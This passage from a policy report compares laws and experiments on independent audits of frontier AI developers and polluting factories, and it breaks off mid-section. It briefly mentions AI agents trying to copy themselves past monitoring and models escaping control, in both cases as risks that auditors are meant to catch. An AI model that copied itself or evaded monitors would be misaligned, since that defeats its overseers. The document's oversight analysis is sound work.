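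Developers had much more to gain from hiring an auditor under the first draft. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version in which certification could have protected a developer from liability when its model caused harm. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to be audited and to look for a lenient auditor. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq's lawyers think this could help an audited company. It could also hurt one, because victims could use the audit as evidence if it found a fault the company never repaired.

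The legislature also dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes the verification organisations as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system exceeded the legal minimum. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

Both statutes are best understood as preparation for later laws. California now defines what an auditor is and will soon have a list of auditors, and a later law could require developers to use the auditors on it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

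### California's next proposals

On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to move faster. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked experts whether the law should place verifiers inside developers' offices.

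Four experts responded with recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline safety standards and to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposals, state officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

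The most important recommendation for assessors is about who hires them. California would license verification organisations and consider assigning them to developers itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to fear from annoying the company. Researchers have tested this idea on factory inspections in Gujarat.

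None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

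It is less clear whether New York requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires one, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. That may be wrong, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's, which has no audit clause. Even if WTOP is right, a single audit would cover only the developer's practices at that time, and the developer could later train several much more capable models without another audit.

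Illinois is the first state to require annual audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest.

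The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send the report to the state. The penalties are the same as New York's, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that Illinois would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations". An auditor can establish from records whether a developer ran a test it had promised in its framework. The objection is stronger when the auditor must judge whether a departure from the framework was serious enough to count as a failure of "substantial" compliance, though financial auditors make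 similar judgements all the time.

A more serious weakness is that each developer writes the standard for its own audit. The White House Accord has the same weakness. The Illinois law lists the subjects a framework must address, but a company that promises little on each will find the audit easier to pass.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have tried to fix this weakness. Their first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of frontier developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

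The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. They put the rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces might be recombined for a vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

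The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and sorts the developers of such models by size:

- A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
- A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

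Both tests count the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a large corporation's small AI subsidiary isn't judged on its own accounts alone.

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published framework, much as in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, but the developer could require that this happen on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

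For a second, deeper check, very large developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company followed its framework and practices and whether they were good enough. It would have to cover internal use as well as released models. It would report at least every six months, the same interval as the audits in the June draft. It would also report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

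The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not veto the report or withdraw after reading it, which some of METR's voluntary agreements allowed.

The public would get only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer would publish within 30 days with its reasons for any redactions. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the department to review a redaction they thought excessive, but verifiers and members of the public could not. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

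The computing threshold could become a larger gap, because the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. As developers find more efficient training methods, they may build a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the bill's duties would not apply to it.

### When is a catastrophic risk adequately mitigated?

Verifiers would judge developers against the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out certain crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escape control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, given the probability and size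 of each.

The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, but the comparison can be written as:

sum of (probability × value of each benefit) > sum of (probability × cost of each catastrophe)

A verifier might value a model's expected benefits at $200 billion and consider one catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, which gives an expected cost of $100 billion, but fail if it were 3%, which gives $300 billion. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Even METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which drew on measured data, had a wide range.

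Unlike a check of the developer's own promises, this standard is the same for every very large developer and requires the verifier to consider how much risk remains after the safeguards. But it sets no upper limit on that risk. A model that might cure many diseases could pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in a model that only wrote advertisements. Developers also have an incentive to overstate the benefits, and the people harmed in a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit.

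### How a verifier could lose its licence

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the verifier departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work
- the verifier lost its independence or failed to meet its legal duties
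- new technology made its methods obsolete
- a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence only if it had identified the fault, recommended an adequate remedy, and could show that the developer had failed to carry it out. Under the bill, a verifier would therefore risk its licence by passing a developer that should have failed, whereas a voluntary assessor often has more to fear from being too critical.

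The rule might also encourage defensive reporting. A verifier could list dozens of possible weaknesses so it can later point to whichever one caused trouble. The rule limits this tactic by requiring the recommended remedy to be adequate, so a vague warning would not protect the verifier's licence.

A verifier that did careless work would risk little beyond losing its licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would take on the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier could compete for clients by being lenient unless the department revoked licences. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the department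 and requires Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report on the market every year.

### What happens after a bad report

A developer that received a critical report would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do in response. The verifier would then give its opinion of that response, and the developer would pass the opinion to the Commerce Department. Refusing to give access or to file these documents could cost the developer up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted.

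Failing to carry out the verifier's recommendations isn't on the list of violations. The department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but its clearest power over a dangerous model would be an emergency order, which is available only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could mean ten years in prison.

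Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is near. This is a fair criticism. For example, a verifier might report that a developer's monitoring misses most attempts by its agents to copy themselves. If the risk were serious but not imminent, the developer could say it will fix the monitoring next year, and the department might be unable to issue any order.

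### The effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. The Act's limits on states are narrower than the freeze in the June draft, which covered state laws on how developers build models. But the freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the Act's limits have no end date.

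The word "new" makes it arguable whether the bill covers laws that states have already passed. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expects it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it does, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place, and California could not adopt the compulsory testing that Newsom's experts recommended. SB 813 and AB 1405 would have a better chance of surviving because they put duties on auditors rather than developers.

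The timing could also leave a gap between the limits on state law and the new federal requirements. The limits would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. Verification would take longer, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after it licensed the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, that requirement might not apply until the second half of 2028.

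### OpenAI's support and the bill's critics

OpenAI's lobbyists back some of the bill's regulatory provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report cited in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. As a very large developer under the bill, OpenAI would face its strictest checks, but it would also deal with one set of national rules instead of several states'. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

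Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, favours national rules but fears a shortage of verifiers. If only three firms qualified and each had a nine-month waiting list, the shortage could keep a company out of the market as effectively as a ban. The newsletter acknowledges that the strictest tier exempts small companies, so a start-up would feel the shortage only once it had grown very large. The bill also delays the duty to hire a verifier until a licensed one has room for a client. The worry is more convincing for the second or third company in the queue, because the deadline depends on only one verifier having capacity, even if there is not enough for every company.

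Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the party's work on AI in the House, thinks third-party audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Government reviewers would have the financial independence and classified knowledge that private verifiers lack. But the government would need to hire many specialists, who are scarce, and a new administration could change how strict the reviews are. Private verifiers could keep working under a new administration, although the department that licensed them would answer to it. The two designs are compatible, since officials could repeat a sample of the verifiers' work, and the FRONTIER Act already lets the department order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings.

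### The measures compared

| Measure and status | Trigger | Assessor | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: Act in force, Code voluntary | A signatory's model has systemic risk and no exception applies | Qualified independent evaluator; the Commission can also appoint experts | Adequate for the test, for example chain of thought, internal signals and a version with few safeguards | Reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | None for breaking the Code alone; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
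| California SB 53: in force | Release of a new frontier model | None required | None required | Developer discloses any outside evaluators' involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed, register due in 2027 | Developer chooses to have an audit | Registered auditor or state-designated verifier | Left to the contract | Report goes to the developer | Auditor can lose its registration or designation |
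| New York RAISE Act: in effect from January 2027 | Developer becomes large enough, if WTOP News is right about the audit | Independent auditor, on the same condition | Unclear | Developer publishes its safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: signed, audits from January 2028 | Every year for developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor with frontier-safety expertise | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
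| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit: bill | Every year for large developers | Independent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification: bill | Continuous for very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Full report to the department; summary and redacted report to the public within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

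## Compulsory audits tested: hiring software in New York and factories in Gujarat

Illinois won't require its first yearly audits of frontier developers until 2028, so nobody can measure their effects yet. But researchers have studied compulsory audits in two other settings. New York City has required employers to audit their hiring software for bias since July 2023, and few employers in the main study had published an audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must hire auditors. When researchers there ran an experiment that changed how auditors got work and were paid, false reports fell by about 80%.

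### New York's duty to audit hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for jobs and promotions. The rules of New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, allow an employer to use such a tool only if an auditor independent of the employer has audited it for bias within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and applicants have received a notice. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

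The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women. The main figure is the impact ratio, for which the law firm Paul Hastings gives the formula:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the group selected most often)

If a tool screens 200 men and 150 women and passes 100 men and 54 women to the next round, the selection rates are 50% for men and 36% for women. The impact ratio for women is therefore 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

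Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.72 and keep using the tool.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

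Two employers can therefore use the same software, but only one may need an audit. If one gives the software's score 50% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and work experience 20%, it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other single factor. If the other gives the score and the interview 40% each, it needs no audit unless the score can overrule the other factors. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and an applicant who sees no audit can't check that decision.

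Most employers also rent their software from a vendor, which usually holds the training data and inner workings that an auditor would want to examine. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023 they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. The employers were a random sample drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships, so the results may not apply to low-paid work.

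Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. If 20 of the employers without a published audit should have had one, 18 of 38 complied (47%). If 300 should have had one, 18 of 318 complied (6%). Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty under it. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed a survey said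 the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had published ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but removed the report before the students began their search and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The auditors were speaking from experience, not from a count, so this evidence can't prove that employers hid bad results. It does fit that explanation better than the idea that nearly every tool was fair.

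Employers had a financial reason to hide bad results, and their lawyers could reasonably conclude that breaking the audit law was safer than obeying it. A single continuing violation would cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.72 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that cost much more.

The rules let an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a few people can be misleading. The published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, and most of those concerned Indigenous people.

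### The state's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective" in a published review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by phoning the city's helpline with mock complaints, and most of their calls never reached the department. A helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. These details come from Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department received two complaints in two years, according to an IT company's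 blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

The department had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits, and found very few problems. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The review did not cover companies that had published nothing.

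In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives almost none will have little evidence of non-compliance, even if it is widespread. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use the city's technical experts more and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

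Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could fix part of the problem without a new law.

### Changes since the Comptroller's review

The department has since become larger and more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that a new research division will have 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from blaming their technology when they break consumer protection law. The department now has less reason to say it lacks the staff or skills to check a bias audit.

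In May, city council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the department with an online complaint portal, according to Hoodline (2026). The portal would solve the helpline problem, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to file a complaint.

Federal and state policy have also changed employers' incentives, in opposite directions. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects, which don't require proof of intent. In December 2025 New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. The state law gives employers a stronger reason to stop using a biased tool, but it also makes an unfavorable audit riskier to publish.

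Connecticut modeled its law partly on New York's but does not require bias audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and staff when software is a substantial factor in a decision about them, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### What New York implies for AI developers

An audit requirement is hard to enforce if the company can privately decide it doesn't apply. Illinois avoids most of this problem by basing the duty on annual revenue, which a developer can't easily redefine. The EU Code's exception for "similarly safe" models is closer to New York's test, because the developer makes the comparison itself. Under California's SB 53, unlike New York's law, a large developer's silence about outside evaluators would be a violation.

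Companies in New York can also see an audit's result before deciding whether to publish it, which lets them withhold a bad one. METR's joint assessment of four developers gave companies a similar choice, since each could read its private report and then withdraw unnoticed. In Illinois, the state will also receive the auditor's report, which makes a bad result much harder to hide.

The comparison with New York is weaker for finding out who has had an audit. New York has a great many employers, most of them using somebody else's software. The few frontier developers build their own models, and journalists would soon notice if one of them skipped a required audit. A poor audit would be harder to notice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret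 it. New York at least prescribes one formula for every audit, while frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

### Gujarat's ordinary audits

Bad incentives can make an audit unreliable even when the measurement is simple. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

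The system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report.

But the low prices of audits suggested that auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800) to carry out, while factories paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories told researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor could make money only by skipping measurements and inventing the numbers.

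### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system and left the rest in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
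|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The factory pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earn more |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant:

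d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / (standard deviation of the repeat readings)

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary between factories, puts different pollutants on the same scale. For sulphur dioxide it was 108 parts per million. If an auditor reported 36 and the college found 90, then d = (36 − 90) / 108 = −0.5, so the auditor had understated the pollution by half a standard deviation. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

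### The effect on false reports

In the second year the colleges also made unannounced repeat measurements at factories in the ordinary system, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. For particulates (fine particles in chimney gases), auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat readings put only 19% there. An invented reading in that range makes a factory appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

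Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported particulate readings just under the limit for 39% of factories, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked in both systems during the same period. They reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, where someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the same firms behaving differently, rather than from good auditors replacing bad ones.

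Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think each change depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy payments began, which is some separate evidence for their effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that change.

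### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

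The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The cuts in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which often still exceeded the limit. These factories probably cut the most because they had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over 10 times the limit.

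The researchers estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat implies for AI developers

California's coming register of AI auditors, with its rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, resembles the safeguards Gujarat had when its audits were failing. Such rules can keep out unqualified auditors, but they don't remove an auditor's reason to please the client. Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, the developer will still choose and pay its auditor. Even an assessor that takes no money from developers depends on them for access, so developers have some of the influence that a factory has when it can hire a different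 auditor.

Newsom's experts suggested that California consider assigning verifiers to developers, and others have proposed paying assessors from a common fund. The Gujarat results support both ideas as parts of a package that included repeat checks, but they don't show that either would work without those checks.

The comparison with AI is weakest for repeat checks. Two competent people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them did the job badly. But AI assessors can disagree widely in good faith even when both are competent, for example over how to count a model's cheating. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with a second assessor, it might reward them for using the most conventional method instead of the best one.

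A second person can check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or kept a monitor switched on. A second auditor could repeat a random fifth of these checks from the original records, much as the engineering colleges did. This would catch invented or careless findings, but it would not reveal that the developer had kept an important question out of the audit's scope or given the auditor four days to answer it. Such limits on scope and time have been more common complaints about AI assessments than fabrication.

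In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms shared the work, so the researchers could assign them at random and compare hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few qualified assessors, so the same assessor would soon return to the same company, and nobody could run a comparable experiment. An assessor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn the client's books, assignments may need to last longer than a year. They add that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, which encourages honesty, but that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough without a regulator.

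Gujarat's regulator could act on what the auditors found. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the factories. Factories that moderately exceeded the limit, and so rarely faced severe penalties, changed little when their auditors reported more honestly. A developer with a serious but less urgent fault might also change little under the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders would not apply.

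## Which developers accept assessment, and why

As of December 2026, AI developers can still largely decide whether to let outsiders assess them, unlike polluting factories in Gujarat, which had to hire auditors. The leading developers have made very different choices.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including who tested each company's flagship model before release. The index did not cover Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

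The table combines the institute's findings with later events. "None found" means the institute looked and found no public mention. "Unknown" means the index does not cover the company, which is not evidence that the company refuses assessment. Names in brackets are the models that outsiders tested.

| Developer | Outside tests before release | Assessment of the company | Publication rights granted | Formal commitments |
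|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AISI (Claude Opus 4.7) | METR's joint assessment, reviews of risk reports, embedded staff | METR needs no approval but accepts narrow redactions; SecureBio needs approval | EU Code, Accord, own policy |
| OpenAI | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio (GPT-6 Astra) | METR's joint assessment, Hugging Face investigation, four narrower projects | Pre-release findings need approval; terms for embedded assessors vary | EU Code, Accord, own policy |
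| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | METR's joint assessment | Google summarises pre-release tests itself; no veto over METR's joint report | EU Code, Accord, own policy |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others (Muse Spark) | METR's joint assessment | Not stated for pre-release tests; no veto over METR's joint report | Accord, own policy; refused the EU Code |
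| xAI | None found for Grok 4.1; unnamed testers for Grok 4 | None found | Testers of Grok 4 could publish after xAI's review | Safety chapter of the EU Code, Accord, own policy |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EU Code |
| Amazon | Unknown | METR lists it as a partner in pilot assessments; details unknown | Unknown | EU Code |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accord |
| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | EU Code |
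| DeepSeek | None found; Concordia AI tested V4 Pro after release | None found | Concordia AI could publish without review or veto | Own policy |
| Alibaba | None found | None found | None found | General pledges, no safety framework |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Written commitments are more common than outside assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, while METR's joint assessment covered four. Mistral signed the EU Code, which calls for outside evaluation, yet the institute found no sign of outside testing. Mistral may have relied on one of the Code's exceptions, so this doesn't prove a breach.

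A developer can also be open in one respect but not another. OpenAI named more outside testers for GPT-5.5 than Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, but it told the institute that outside testing finished only after staff across the company had begun using the model. Meta said its outside tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use.

DeepSeek gave its assessor, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, more freedom to publish than Google gave its pre-release testers. But Concordia AI had only black-box access, so it had few secrets to reveal. A developer will find it harder to grant publication rights to an assessor that has read its training records.

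A developer's willingness to be assessed also changes over time. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had commissioned no outside tests. Later that year it told the institute that unnamed evaluators had tested Grok 4, with more than five weeks of access to a version without safety training. In 2026 it did not answer the survey.

### How the index scores missing answers

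The institute sent each of the nine companies 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (the Chinese developer of the GLM models) replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Staff at the institute put the replies and the public evidence into grading sheets, and wrote "No public mention" or "Not specified" where they found nothing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The institute sets no fixed deduction for a gap, so each expert decided what the gap meant. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that ignores it can lose marks for that alone.

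The final scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, were:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside tests of its flagship model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral said nothing on the subject. All four received an F for risk assessment. That grade covers six indicators, so outside testing may not have decided it, but Z.ai seems to have gained little by disclosing the lack of tests.

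Missing information hurt grades less when a company had plenty of other evidence. Anthropic shared the top grade for risk assessment, a C+, even though it did not say whether it had financial ties to its testers or whether they had finished testing before broad internal use. The experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information on whistleblowing. Some found little to grade at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

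The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies say. Its focus on flagship models also leaves out some assessments. Its sheet on independent review of safety evaluations lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR had by then reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's flagship in the index was the newer Opus 4.7.

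### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the institute graded it. On 3 December, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish its weights.

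The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels for each:

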